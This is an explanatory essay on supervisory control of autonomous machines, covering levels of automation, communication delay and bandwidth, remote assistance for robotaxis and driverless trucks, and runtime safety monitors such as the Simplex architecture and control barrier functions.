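# Supervising autonomous systems with few people and little communication: agility, reliability and oversight

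## What supervisory control is and why its three aims conflict

In supervisory control, a human sets a machine's goals and limits and steps in from time to time, while a computer does the continuous work of steering, heating, flying or gripping. Power stations, airliners, factory robots, spacecraft and undersea vehicles run this way at least part of the time, and so do delivery robots and some software agents. It suits tasks that vary too much for a fixed program but are too distant, long or numerous for a person to control by hand.

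The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with an office. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, compare the operator to the head of a staff, who gives general directives and receives summaries while the staff work out the details. The more capable the staff, the less the head has to get involved. Under their strict definition, one or more people set the initial conditions for a computer, adjust it intermittently and receive information from it, while the computer closes a control loop through sensors and effectors. This means that the computer repeatedly measures the result of an action, compares it with the goal and corrects the difference, with no person in between.

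A looser definition also includes computers that turn commands into detailed actions, or condense data for a display, without checking the result against the world. Operators may be unable to tell such a computer from one that meets the strict definition, since in both cases everything they see and do passes through the computer. But only the strict kind keeps correcting its course when the operator looks away.

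A lift shows how supervisory control differs from manual control and from full automation. In a manually controlled lift, an attendant works a lever and pulls the doors shut. In a fully automatic lift, a timer and a sensor work the doors, and there is no attendant. Sheridan and Hennessy describe a case in between, where the doors close automatically but an attendant can press a button to reopen them for a passenger hurrying towards them. The button overrides one automatic mode with another, so the attendant never moves the doors by hand.

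Thomas Sheridan, the MIT engineer who did most to establish the field, divides the supervisor's work into five tasks:

- **Plan:** decide what the computer should do and when it should stop.
- **Teach:** turn the plan into instructions that the computer can carry out.
- **Monitor:** watch the automatic operation and make small adjustments.
- **Intervene:** break into the loop to stop a task, start another or take over by hand.
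- **Learn:** draw on the experience to plan better next time.

These tasks run at different speeds. Monitoring and adjusting repeat at very short intervals, the supervisor returns to teaching somewhat later after an intervention, and learning feeds into planning over a long period. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, adds a step between monitoring and intervening: discovering that the machine has failed or finished. The same paper distinguishes the computer that interacts with the human from the computers that run the individual machines. A single human-interactive computer can serve many of these machine computers, often over a link with signal delay or narrow bandwidth.

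### Where the idea came from

The subject began with that gap. In the 1940s, engineers at Argonne National Laboratory built mechanical arms that let an operator handle radioactive material from outside a sealed cell. Electric servos and closed-circuit television later replaced the mechanical linkage, so the operator could sit any distance away. But over a long enough distance, the picture arrives late. An operator who stops pushing when they see contact has already pushed for too long, and delayed force feedback to the operator's hand makes the control loop unstable.

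Sheridan advised Ferrell's doctoral thesis, *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (1964). The thesis overturned an earlier belief that delay would make remote manipulation impossible, according to McCandlish (1966) in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*. Operators coped by making a move, waiting to see what it had done, and moving again. If a task takes T₀ seconds without delay and needs n waits of τ seconds each, this strategy lengthens it to roughly T₀ + nτ seconds.

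McCandlish, a master's student of Sheridan's, tested whether some local intelligence in the manipulator would help. Subjects watched a screen and used a pair of simulated jaws to grip a block, carry it across and lower it into a narrow hole. They could do all of this by hand or call up three automatic routines for the delicate parts. With no delay and no routines, each of the two subjects in the final experiment needed about 90 seconds. A delay of 12.8 seconds raised that to 210 seconds for one and 230 for the other, which is the increase you would expect from waiting out the delay nine to eleven times.

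With the routines switched on and the delay in place, commands per run fell by a third, from about 30 to 20 for one subject and from 24 to 16 for the other. McCandlish used the number of commands to measure how much attention the task demanded. Completion time did not improve. The first subject took 207 seconds and the second took 286, which was slower than by hand. The routines were probably the reason, since they lengthened the job by about half even without a delay. The experiment is limited evidence because it used only two people and a flat simulated block, but the early benefit was in human attention, not speed.

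In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, Sheridan dates the wider argument to a 1967 paper with Ferrell, which presented supervisory control as a way around the delay. Supervisory control was also useful without delay, wherever a gripper had to react faster than a distant operator could to avoid a collision or a dropped object. By 1993, when Sheridan's *Space teleoperation through time delay* reviewed thirty years of research, supervisory control ranged from a local reflex on contact to much higher levels of automation at the remote site.

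For some vehicles the gap is so wide that a supervisor cannot even approve the next step. Watson and Scheidt (2005), in *Autonomous Systems*, writing at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), give the example of New Horizons, the laboratory's probe to Pluto, with a one-way signal delay of up to four hours at its destination. A craft in low Earth orbit can leave nearly all planning and repair to people on the ground. A deep-space craft cannot, and an undersea vehicle with a poor acoustic link to the surface is in much the same position. Watson and Scheidt derive the same four requirements for both. The vehicle must:

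- develop a mission plan that is well defined and yet open to change;
- execute the plan and modify it if necessary;
- react appropriately, if not optimally, to anomalies;
- coordinate with human controllers.

The fourth requirement survives even at Pluto. Less contact changes what the humans do, and it makes each message count for more.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers describe a human's role by its relation to the control loop. A human is *in the loop* when the system cannot act until that human acts or approves. A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while the human watches and can stop it. A human *out of the loop* takes no part in the decision. Human-factors researchers also use "out of the loop" for people who are supposed to be supervising but have lost track of what the machine is doing. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and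 workload* (1999) discusses intermediate levels of automation as a remedy for this loss of awareness, because they keep the operator involved.

The best-known set of such levels goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. In short form, and in the wording that later became usual, the ten levels are these:

| Level | What the computer does |
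|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the human does everything |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the human |
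| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the human |

Levels 1 to 5 put the human in the loop, levels 6 and 7 put the human on the loop, and the higher levels gradually take the human out of it. If the supervisor does not answer a message, the system stops at level 5 but proceeds at level 6. For a designer who expects a busy supervisor or a broken link, the step from 5 to 6 may matter more than any other on the scale.

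Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2008), in *Adaptive Autonomy for a Human-Robot Architecture*, object that the scale ignores the mission and the complexity of the surroundings. A system operating at level 7 poses far more risk in a crowded street than in an empty warehouse.

### Three aims that a designer can measure

Designers want three things from a supervised system, and each needs a definition that someone could check.

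*Agility* is how quickly and widely the system can change its behaviour when the situation changes, without waiting for a human. Its two measures are the time from the change to a suitable new action and the share of changes that the system handles alone.

*Reliability* is the probability that the system does its task without a failure that matters, over a stated time and set of conditions. The probability depends heavily on the time and conditions, which are easy to leave out. For example, if a robot completes each delivery with probability 0.999 and failures are independent, its chance of completing a thousand deliveries in a row is only about 37%.

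*Oversight* is the ability of a human to know what the system is doing and to change or stop it in time. "In time" can be written as an inequality. The supervisor has to notice, understand and decide, and the signals have to travel both ways, all before the harm happens:

t(notice) + t(decide) + t(link) < t(harm)

For a spacecraft at Pluto, the communication delay alone can be as long as eight hours for the round trip. On a city street the delay may be a fraction of a second, but a robot can still tip off a kerb faster than anyone can react. Whether a person can oversee a decision therefore depends on the decision. Watson and Scheidt describe the usual architecture of autonomous vehicles as three layers of control, which plan over hours, execute the plan over minutes and react within seconds. A supervisor may be able to oversee planning and execution, but the vehicle has to react correctly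 without help.

### A robot at a blocked pavement

Suppose a small delivery robot meets scaffolding that blocks the whole pavement. It could roll down the kerb, follow the edge of the road for ten metres and climb back up, or it could send a message and wait.

Waiting for approval makes the robot less agile. If it meets two such obstacles an hour and an answer takes three minutes, it stands still for a tenth of its working time. It also gets in the way when it has to wait in an awkward place, such as beside scaffolding.

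Improvising gets the parcel moving but makes the robot less predictable. Travelling ten metres in the road may be harmless here but lethal in the next street, where buses run along the kerb. Engineers measured the robot's reliability on the manoeuvres they tested, so their figure may not cover one that the software puts together on the spot.

Forbidding all improvisation does not guarantee reliability either, because a system that cannot depart from its rules may fail in cases its designers did not foresee. Watson and Scheidt give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which followed fixed rules and shut down its descent engines before reaching the surface because of a false signal from its landing-leg sensors. Altimeter data on board would have exposed the error, but the engineers had not foreseen the case and no rule used the data.

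Another option is to have someone watch each robot all the time, ready to stop it at the kerb. Twenty robots would need twenty watchers, which is the labour autonomy was meant to save. They would also have to stay alert through hours in which nothing happens, which people do badly.

These problems make one another worse. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that an operator acts on how trustworthy the system seems, which may differ from how trustworthy it is. An operator who doubts the system spends extra time checking its low-level functions, and past some point prefers to do the job by hand. If a robot surprises its supervisor twice in a morning, the extra checking may well take up all the time the robot saved at the scaffolding.

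Mercier and colleagues describe the general problem as a trade-off between manual control, which people usually trust but which adds to the operator's workload, and full autonomy, which is often less reliable in uncertain surroundings. They add that operators also make mistakes, so keeping a human in the loop does not guarantee safety. Researchers still disagree about how much a better division of decisions between operator and system can ease the trade-off.

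### The terms that the design uses

Four terms describe what a designer can settle before the robot ever reaches the scaffolding.

The *operating domain* is the set of conditions (place, weather, speed, traffic and task) for which engineers designed and tested the system. For the robot, it might be mapped pavements at least a metre wide, in daylight and without snow.

The *constraint boundary* is the set of limits on states and actions within which the system may choose freely. It might forbid the robot to enter the road, exceed walking pace or come within half a metre of a person, but let it choose its own route. Because the domain describes conditions in the world rather than the robot's conduct, snowfall can take the robot out of its domain while it is still within its constraint boundary.

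A *request for help* is a message from the system requesting information, confirmation or a decision from a supervisor. McCandlish described this in 1966, with a machine that would carry out complex instructions if it could and request further instructions if it could not. In *remote assistance*, the supervisor replies with advice or confirmation and the robot continues to drive itself, whereas in *remote driving* a distant human steers and brakes directly.

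A *fallback* is what the system does on its own when it cannot continue normally and no human has answered. It should bring the system to a stable state, the *minimal risk condition*, which for the robot could mean standing close to a wall with its lights on. Spacecraft engineers have long used a similar method called "safing". The craft regularly checks whether its readings are within a permitted range and, if they are not, switches at once to a known safe state. This leaves time to find a better response. Fallbacks are easier for ground vehicles, because most can simply stop, while an aircraft needs active control to stay in the air. For New Horizons, even the standard response to a fault might have been wrong during the flyby.

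A designer first divides decisions between the machine and the supervisor, then sets and enforces the boundary, and then decides how far the system may replan and learn within it. Next, the designer writes rules for requesting help and a plan for when nobody answers. The designer can then work out how many systems one person can supervise, prepare that person to intervene, and gather the evidence that would justify supervising less.

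## Dividing decisions between the machine and the supervisor

A designer lists the decisions the system will face and asks the same questions about each. How soon must the system act, and how long would a human answer take? How much harm could a wrong decision do, and could anyone undo it? Who has the information needed to decide well? The designer considers time first because it alone can determine who decides. Even if everyone would prefer a human decision, the machine has to decide when a human answer would arrive after the deadline.

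### The time budget

For a moving vehicle, the inequality for oversight turns into a distance. With t(human) standing for noticing and deciding together, a vehicle at speed v covers this much ground before an answer arrives:

distance = v × (t(link) + t(human))

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), the round trip over the link takes 0.5 seconds, and the supervisor needs 8 seconds to understand and answer. The car travels 10 × 8.5 = 85 metres before the answer reaches it. The 8 seconds is an assumption, and someone looking at an unfamiliar street may well need longer.

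Suppose a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead. If the car's software reacts within 0.3 seconds and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the car stops after 13 metres. A car that waited for the supervisor would hit the pedestrian after 1.5 seconds and get the supervisor's answer 70 metres further on. But if the road is closed 300 metres ahead, the car has 30 seconds before it reaches the closure, which is more than enough time for the supervisor to choose a detour.

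| Decision | Time available at 10 m/s | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Brake for a pedestrian 15 m ahead | 1.5 s | Machine only |
| Pass a lorry blocking the lane 60 m ahead | 6 s, or more if the car stops | Machine, or a human once the car has stopped |
| Choose a detour round a road closed 300 m ahead | 30 s | Either |
| Choose which streets to serve tomorrow | Hours | Either |

A faster network would hardly change the table, since removing the link delay only shortens the distance from 85 metres to 80. Slowing down helps more. If the car's sensors detect an obstacle at 40 metres, the car can get an answer before reaching it as long as it is travelling below 40 / 8.5 = 4.7 metres per second. Stopping helps most, because a car that can safely stand still can wait as long as it needs to. The supervisor can therefore decide what to do about the lorry, even though the car would otherwise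 reach it in 6 seconds.

Some companies already write this rule into their safety requirements. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) explains the policy of Aurora, a driverless-truck company, to Edward Markey, a US senator who was investigating remote operators. If a remote specialist does not respond to a truck's request, for whatever reason, the truck's safety should not suffer. Under this policy, a designer may leave a decision to humans only if the truck stays safe without their answer.

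When there is enough time for a human to respond, whether the system should wait depends partly on how much harm an action could do and how easily it can be reversed. A wrong turn delays a car by a few minutes, and the car can correct it at the next junction. A car that drives onto a railway crossing with no room on the far side may be unable to get clear before a train arrives. Small moves can also be hard to undo. The delivery robot at the scaffolding can easily roll down the kerb, but it will be stuck in the road if the kerb is too high for it to climb back.

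Finally, the division depends on who knows more. A car's sensors can measure the gap to a cyclist better than a supervisor can judge it from compressed video. But the supervisor is more likely to understand why a police officer is waving traffic onto the wrong side of the road, or to realize that a "road closed" sign is left over from yesterday. If neither has the information, the system should stop or gather more data, because the supervisor would also be guessing.

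Some grave and irreversible decisions must be made before anyone could respond. People can still influence these decisions beforehand by testing the software, restricting where the system operates, or setting a lower speed so that emergencies rarely arise.

### How delay and bandwidth limit the supervisor

Radio signals take roughly 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, depending on the planets' positions. If the delay is 10 minutes each way, a rover moving at 4 centimetres per second will travel 48 metres before it receives a reply, even if its supervisors respond instantly. People on Earth can therefore choose where the rover should go and which slopes it must avoid, but the rover has to steer round rocks by itself.

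Undersea vehicles have a different problem. Radio does not travel far through seawater, so they communicate by sound, which moves at about 1,500 metres per second. A vehicle 3 kilometres from its ship has a delay of only 2 seconds each way, which is short enough for many decisions. But the link is narrow. If it carries 1,000 bits per second, a 100-kilobyte picture takes 800 seconds to send, or more than 13 minutes. The link time therefore needs another term:

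t(link) = 2 × distance / signal speed + message size / data rate

The vehicle could instead send 20 bytes giving a position, a type of object and a level of confidence. That takes less than a fifth of a second, plus the travel time of the sound. The supervisor can then answer quickly, but sees only the vehicle's conclusion. A supervisor who receives "rock, 80 per cent" can decide whether the vehicle should take a closer look, but cannot check whether the object looks like a rock.

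Communication delay limits which decisions a human can make, and limited bandwidth restricts what the human knows when making them. A designer who considers only how autonomous the vehicle is will miss this difference.

### Four stages that a designer can automate separately

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offer a better question: which functions should the designer automate, and how far? They divide a task into four stages:

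1. **Information acquisition:** collecting data, for example by scanning the seabed with sonar.
2. **Information analysis:** working out what the data mean, such as whether an echo comes from a rock or a wreck.
3. **Decision and action selection:** choosing what to do about it.
4. **Action implementation:** doing it.

Each stage has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. The undersea vehicle needs high automation in the first two stages because the link cannot carry the sonar images, and in the fourth because nobody can steer it from the ship in a current. A person can still handle the third stage. A single rating for the whole system, such as "mostly autonomous", would hide the fact that a person makes the main choice using evidence the machine has already interpreted.

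Parasuraman and colleagues choose levels of automation first by their effects on the operator's mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. They then consider the automation's reliability, the consequences of a wrong action and the ease of integrating the parts. The order matters because automation changes what people do as well as reducing their work. For instance, automating the analysis saves the sonar operator hours of studying echoes, but without that practice the operator may become worse at spotting a bad classification.

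It is less clear how well such models predict what operators do. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a critique by Kaber, agree with him that models based on human information processing may not describe operators in complex systems, in which case the predictions fail to match what people observe in practice. Designers therefore have good reason to use the four stages to describe who does what, and to test the effects on operators separately.

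### Advice, confirmation and remote driving

Companies that run robotaxis and driverless trucks on public roads have to divide decisions between the vehicles and remote staff. In February 2026, Senator Markey asked seven of these companies how they use remote staff, and *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), published by his office, compares their answers. All seven have staff who help the vehicles remotely, but the help takes several forms.

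| Form of input | What the human sends | Who steers |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Information or a suggested path | The vehicle, which may reject the advice |
| Confirmation | Approval of the vehicle's own plan | The vehicle, after a final check |
| Prompt to creep | A command to move a short way very slowly | The vehicle, within a fixed manoeuvre |
| Remote driving | Continuous steering and speed commands | The human |

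Waymo, which runs the largest of these robotaxi services, has human agents advise its vehicles. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the agents (about 70 on duty for 3,000 vehicles) respond to specific requests rather than watch the vehicles continuously, and the vehicle can use or reject their advice. In its letter to Markey, Waymo gives the average response time as "a matter of seconds". The car keeps driving while it waits, and usually resolves the question before the agent replies. If so, many of these requests are precautions, and a slow answer to them matters little.

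May Mobility and Motional let agents confirm a car's plan as well as suggest one. In an example from Motional's letter, a car meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up area. It stops and sends a description of the situation with a proposed plan. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get round the queue. The car checks its surroundings again just before it moves and stays put if something is in the way.

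In both designs the machine makes the final decision, whereas the usual picture is of a human vetoing a computer. This is because the agent's view of the street is several seconds old by the time an approval arrives, while the car's is current. But the car can reject advice only when it detects the danger. US investigators found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after a remote agent gave the car wrong information.

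Waymo has a narrower tool, the prompt to creep, for a car that has stopped on a fast road in the lane next to the hard shoulder. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used this tool outside training. Tesla's operators can give a car a similar "nudge" forwards or backwards.

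Tesla is the only one of the seven that also allows remote driving. In its letter, Tesla calls this a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. The operator can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits the speed to 10 mph. The software also checks the connection quality and the vehicle's health before it accepts any commands.

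These limits reduce the harm of a mistake but do not prevent mistakes. Electrek (2026) reports three crashes while a Tesla operator was driving remotely. In July 2025 a car in Austin would not move forward, so an operator took control, accelerated, turned left and drove it over the kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another operator in Austin hit a construction barricade at 9 mph, and the third crash happened in Houston. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, which reproduces Tesla's account to the regulator, indicates that the operator in the January crash followed the takeover rule, since the car was stationary at the time. Both Austin cars had a safety monitor on board and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

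Outsiders can't calculate a crash rate from the three crashes because they don't know how often Tesla's operators take over. None of the seven companies told Markey how often its remote staff intervene. Still, the crashes are consistent with the difference between driving a car remotely and advising it. A remote driver has to use a camera to see the obstacle, judge the distance and steer around it, while an adviser can leave all of that to the car.

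#### How much delay each form tolerates

The companies' one-way delays range from about 100 to 300 milliseconds:

- **May Mobility:** 100 to 140 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500.
- **Waymo:** a median of 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 to those abroad.
- **Nuro:** 200 milliseconds.
- **Motional:** 300 milliseconds from the car to the agent and 80 in the other direction.
- **Zoox:** a worst case of 333 milliseconds.

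Aurora and Tesla gave no figure for the delay. This matters little for Aurora, because its staff only advise. It matters more for Tesla, whose operators drive the car remotely. Research cited by the Office of Senator Markey suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph, a car moves 1.3 metres in that time. A fence can easily be that close, and the operator has to keep correcting the steering using an out-of-date picture.

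Markey's office also worries about delay in remote assistance and criticises Waymo for its slower connections abroad. The time budget supports this criticism less, because an extra 100 milliseconds each way adds 2 metres to the 85 that the car in the example travels while it waits. An agent who takes 2 seconds longer to understand the scene adds 20 metres. When remote agents give advice, limiting the total time to a correct answer would therefore probably improve safety more than limiting connection delay alone.

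No federal standard sets a limit for either. In March 2026 the Office of Senator Markey (2026) said that he would introduce legislation to set standards for the delay between vehicle and operator. Holland & Knight (2026) report that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, is revising its guidance on automated vehicles for the first time since 2017, and that the topics include remote assistance.

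A designer has to revisit the division as the machine improves. At Motional, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022. The company says the share has since fallen to about 6% because its cars have become better at changing lanes and getting around obstacles.

### Does more autonomy mean less control?

Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels form a single scale, on which more automation means less human control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this one-dimensional view has misled designers, including the engineers who defined the six standard levels of driving automation. He puts human control and automation on separate axes and claims that a good design can often score high on both.

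One of his examples is a phone camera. The software sets the focus and aperture and compensates for shaking hands. The user still frames the picture, previews the result and can tap the screen to focus on a face instead of a bush.

Shneiderman's example of a pump for pain medicine has higher stakes. A plain drip gives a fixed dose, with little automation and little human control. A more automated pump could vary the dose using sensors, but sensors cannot measure how much pain the patient feels. Giving the patient a trigger solves that problem but creates a risk of overdose, so the pump needs a lockout of typically 6 to 10 minutes between doses and a limit on the total over several hours. In Shneiderman's preferred design, the patient still triggers each dose and software chooses a suitable amount for that patient, so each makes the decision it has the information for. Staff at a hospital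 control centre monitor hundreds of these pumps.

The pump is good evidence that a designer can add automation without taking control away. So is his criticism of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots' manual did not mention MCAS, its automatic flight-control system. Boeing could have told pilots about MCAS and trained them to override it without making it any less automatic.

He is less fair to the four-stage model, which he sees as refining the ten levels while keeping full automation as the goal. But Parasuraman and colleagues set out to help designers decide *whether* to automate each function, and their model allows for a machine that gathers, analyses and acts while a human decides, which already combines a lot of automation with a lot of control.

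Short deadlines are a harder test of Shneiderman's claim. He accepts that airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers leave no time for human intervention, and classes them as high in automation and low in human control. For these, he asks for extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. His successful examples all leave the human enough time. A photographer, for instance, can wait for the software to focus and can usually take the picture again. For cars, he imagines regional centres, similar to air-traffic control, where staff manage the flow of thousands of vehicles and change road speeds to suit the weather. The staff would control decisions that take minutes, but they could not intervene when a particular car has to brake for a child.

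A slow link brings back the trade-off between human control and automation, even when nothing urgent is happening. The team on Earth can have full control over the rover's destination while the rover does all its own steering, so control and automation are both high. But if the team wanted to approve every 48 metres of driving, the rover would drive for 20 minutes and then wait at least 20 minutes for permission, which would at least halve its progress. Better displays and software cannot shorten that wait.

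The ten levels therefore apply to single decisions, and Shneiderman's claim applies to whole systems. When a decision has a short deadline or depends on a slow link, giving the human more control leaves the machine less freedom to act. But a whole system involves many decisions, and it can be highly automated in the fast ones while humans keep firm control of the slow ones. Shneiderman's claim is hard to test beyond such examples because, as he acknowledges, researchers still need to develop objective measures of control and autonomy.

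### Approval, veto or report

Once the designer knows that a human could contribute to a decision, they usually choose between requiring human approval before the action (level 5 of the ten-level scale), giving the human a limited time to veto it (level 6), and having the machine report it afterwards (level 7).

They differ in how many mistakes get through. Let p be the share of the system's proposals that are wrong, d the probability that a supervisor who examines a wrong proposal recognises it, and q the probability that the supervisor examines it before the veto period ends. The share of proposals that become wrong actions is then:

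- approval: p × (1 − d)
- veto: p × (1 − q × d)
- report: p

Suppose 2% of proposals are wrong, and the supervisor recognises 90% of the wrong ones when reviewing them but can review only 60% of proposals in time to veto them. Out of a thousand proposals, approval lets through 2 wrong actions, a veto about 9 and a report all 20. These figures are invented, and they make approval look more reliable than it is likely to be, since a person who has just approved two hundred good plans in a row is unlikely to examine the next one as carefully.

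Requiring a supervisor's approval suits decisions with severe or irreversible consequences, provided that the system can wait somewhere safe and the supervisor has information that the system lacks. A delivery robot about to enter a road qualifies if it can wait on the pavement without blocking anyone. Approval is a poor choice for stopping, because the robot would keep moving while it waited for permission, and that delay is dangerous.

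A time-limited veto suits frequent decisions that are usually right and do moderate harm when wrong. It mainly limits the longest wait and may not shorten the average one. If a supervisor would have approved in 5 seconds, a 30-second veto period saves no time unless pressing "approve" ends it early. The period also has to be longer than the whole time budget. With a 10-minute delay each way, a 15-minute veto period for a Mars rover would expire before any objection could arrive.

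The main weakness of a veto is that silence may mean the supervisor agrees, has not looked or never received the message. The system can rule out the last possibility by requiring an automatic acknowledgement that the plan has appeared on the supervisor's screen, but this doesn't show that anyone read it. Silence is therefore not sufficient consent for an action that could kill someone.

Reporting afterwards is the only option when the deadline is shorter than the time budget. It's also sensible for actions that are easy to undo, where asking first would waste time. The report has to arrive while someone can still use it, either to reverse the action or to improve the next decision. For example, a robot that finds scaffolding across the pavement can turn back and take another street without permission. If it reports the scaffolding at once, the supervisor can mark the pavement as closed before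 the other nineteen robots get there.

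## Setting the limits and enforcing them while the system runs

When a car has to brake before a supervisor could respond, people can influence it only through limits they set beforehand. The same is true of the delivery robot that turns back from the scaffolding, since nobody checks its new route before it sets off. The designer has to write the constraint boundary in a form a computer can test many times a second. The system also needs a way to enforce the boundary when its main software makes a mistake.

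### Writing the boundary down

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, write each limit as an inequality. The system's *state*, x, is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, such as its position, speed and fuel. A function φ turns x into a single number. The system is keeping the limit as long as φ(x) ≥ 0, and the size of φ(x) shows how much room is left. For two aircraft that must stay at least 30 metres apart, φ is the distance between them minus 30.

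For the delivery robot, the list might begin like this:

| Kind of limit | In words | As a test |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden state | Never exceed walking pace | 1.5 m/s − speed ≥ 0 |
| Forbidden state | Never move while a person is within half a metre | speed = 0, or distance − 0.5 m ≥ 0 |
| Forbidden action | Never enter the road without approval | next move stays on the pavement, or approval received |
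| Resource limit | Always keep enough charge to reach a charger | charge − charge needed ≥ 0 |
| Edge of the operating domain | End the trip if snow starts to settle | no snow detected, or fallback under way |

Limits need to be worded as rules about the robot's own actions, because it can't control its surroundings. For example, it can keep a rule against moving while someone is within half a metre, but not a rule that people must always be at least that far away, since a pedestrian can walk right up to it. It can't prevent snow either, so the limit at the edge of the domain governs how the robot responds to snow.

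All of these are hard limits, which the robot may not break for any benefit. Punctuality, a smooth ride and low energy use are preferences, which the robot can trade against each other. The distinction disappears if the designer combines limits and preferences into one score. If the robot loses 1 point for each second of delay and 100 points for squeezing past a pedestrian, squeezing past scores better whenever it saves more than 100 seconds.

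Turning every preference into a hard limit can leave the system with no permitted action. If one rule forbids stopping on a level crossing and another forbids moving near people, a robot in a crowd on the crossing is not allowed to stop or to move. The designer has to decide in advance which rule takes priority, and which limits, if any, the system may later adjust through learning.

A system can be within all its limits and still be unable to avoid breaking one a second later. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 mph. It has broken no limit because it has not hit the wall, but no brakes could stop it in time. They distinguish the *constraint set*, which contains every state that breaks no limit, from the *safe set*, which contains only the states from which the system can keep within its limits. The safe set is smaller, and its size depends on the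 car's brakes, engine and control software. An enforcement mechanism has to keep the car inside the safe set, because at the edge of the constraint set it is usually too late to prevent a crash.

### The Simplex architecture

*Runtime assurance* methods check a system's actions during operation and change the unsafe ones. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture of computer scientist Lui Sha. It combines two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other (Crenshaw, 2008). Engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment and to update control software while it was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

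The architecture has three parts:

- **The main controller** is capable but unproven. It might be a neural network, a complicated planning program or a human pilot.
- **The backup controller** is simple enough for engineers to prove that it works. Often it only brings the system to a halt.
- **The runtime monitor** is a small, separately checked component that watches the system and transfers control to the backup when necessary.

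Many times a second, they go through the same steps:

1. The main controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the action would lead to.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup, starting from that predicted state, could keep every limit and reach a state where the system can safely remain.
4. If it could, the monitor lets the action through. If not, the backup takes over.

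The monitor allows an action only if the backup could still succeed afterwards, so the backup can also succeed at the next step. As long as the system starts in a safe state and the predictions are right, the backup never takes over too late. This argument does not depend on what the main controller does, so engineers can replace that controller without repeating the proof, which saves a lot of work when the software changes every few weeks.

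For step 3, engineers can calculate a safe region in advance and have the monitor check whether the predicted state lies inside it. This needs little onboard computing power, but the region is hard to calculate for a complex machine and is usually smaller than it needs to be. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup from each predicted state. The simulation adapts more easily to new surroundings, but it becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs.

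The simulation has to end in a safe state, such as a ground vehicle standing still, a fixed-wing aircraft circling or a spacecraft in a safe orbit. With this method, even the backup can be unproven, because if it fails to produce an acceptable new plan, the system follows the last plan that passed the monitor's check. The proof then depends on the monitor and the stored plan.

Simplex does not make a poor main controller useful. A car whose software repeatedly commands dangerous moves will keep stopping and starting. Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

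### The last moment to brake

For a vehicle approaching an obstacle, the switching rule is a short formula. A vehicle at speed v that brakes at a steady rate a stops within v²/(2a) metres. Before that, it travels v × delay metres while the monitor reacts and the brakes engage. The backup can succeed only if the monitor switches while the obstacle is at least this far away:

distance = v²/(2a) + v × delay

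With braking at 5 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.5 seconds, the distances are:

| Speed | Travelled during the delay | Travelled while braking | Switching distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 2.5 m | 5 m |
| 10 m/s | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m |
| 20 m/s | 10 m | 40 m | 50 m |

Doubling the speed from 10 to 20 metres per second more than triples the switching distance, because the braking part grows with the square of the speed.

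A cautious designer might add a margin of 10 metres, so that the car at 20 metres per second brakes at 60 metres instead of 50. This makes the car less agile in two ways. The main controller has half a second less to find an alternative to braking, such as changing lanes. If a lorry blocking the lane pulls away when the car is 55 metres from it, the car with the margin has already braked unnecessarily. The car also has to drive more slowly where it can't see far ahead. If its sensors can see only 50 metres, the margin reduces its top safe speed from 20 to 17.7 metres per second.

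The designer can regain some agility without giving up safety by shortening the delay. At 20 metres per second, cutting the delay from 0.5 to 0.1 seconds shortens the switching distance by 8 metres, which nearly offsets the margin.

### Control barrier functions

A monitor that switches straight from normal driving to full braking gives passengers a rough ride. It may also *chatter*, switching back and forth at the edge of the safe set and wearing out the brakes. Auto GCAS, a system that prevents fighter aircraft from hitting the ground, avoids chattering by holding its recovery manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear. A *control barrier function* allows gentler intervention.

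The function h(x) measures how much room the system has left, and the safe set consists of all states where h(x) ≥ 0. The rule is that h may not fall faster than α·h, where α is a positive number chosen by the designer:

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

If α is 0.5 per second and h is 20 metres, h may fall by up to 10 metres per second. At 2 metres, it may fall by only 1 metre per second, and at zero it must not fall at all. A system that starts in the safe set and obeys the rule therefore never leaves it.

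For the car, h can be the distance d to the obstacle minus the braking distance, so h = d − v²/(2a). To keep the arithmetic short, this leaves out the delay. If the car accelerates at u (a negative u means braking), the rule works out as:

u ≤ a × (α·h/v − 1)

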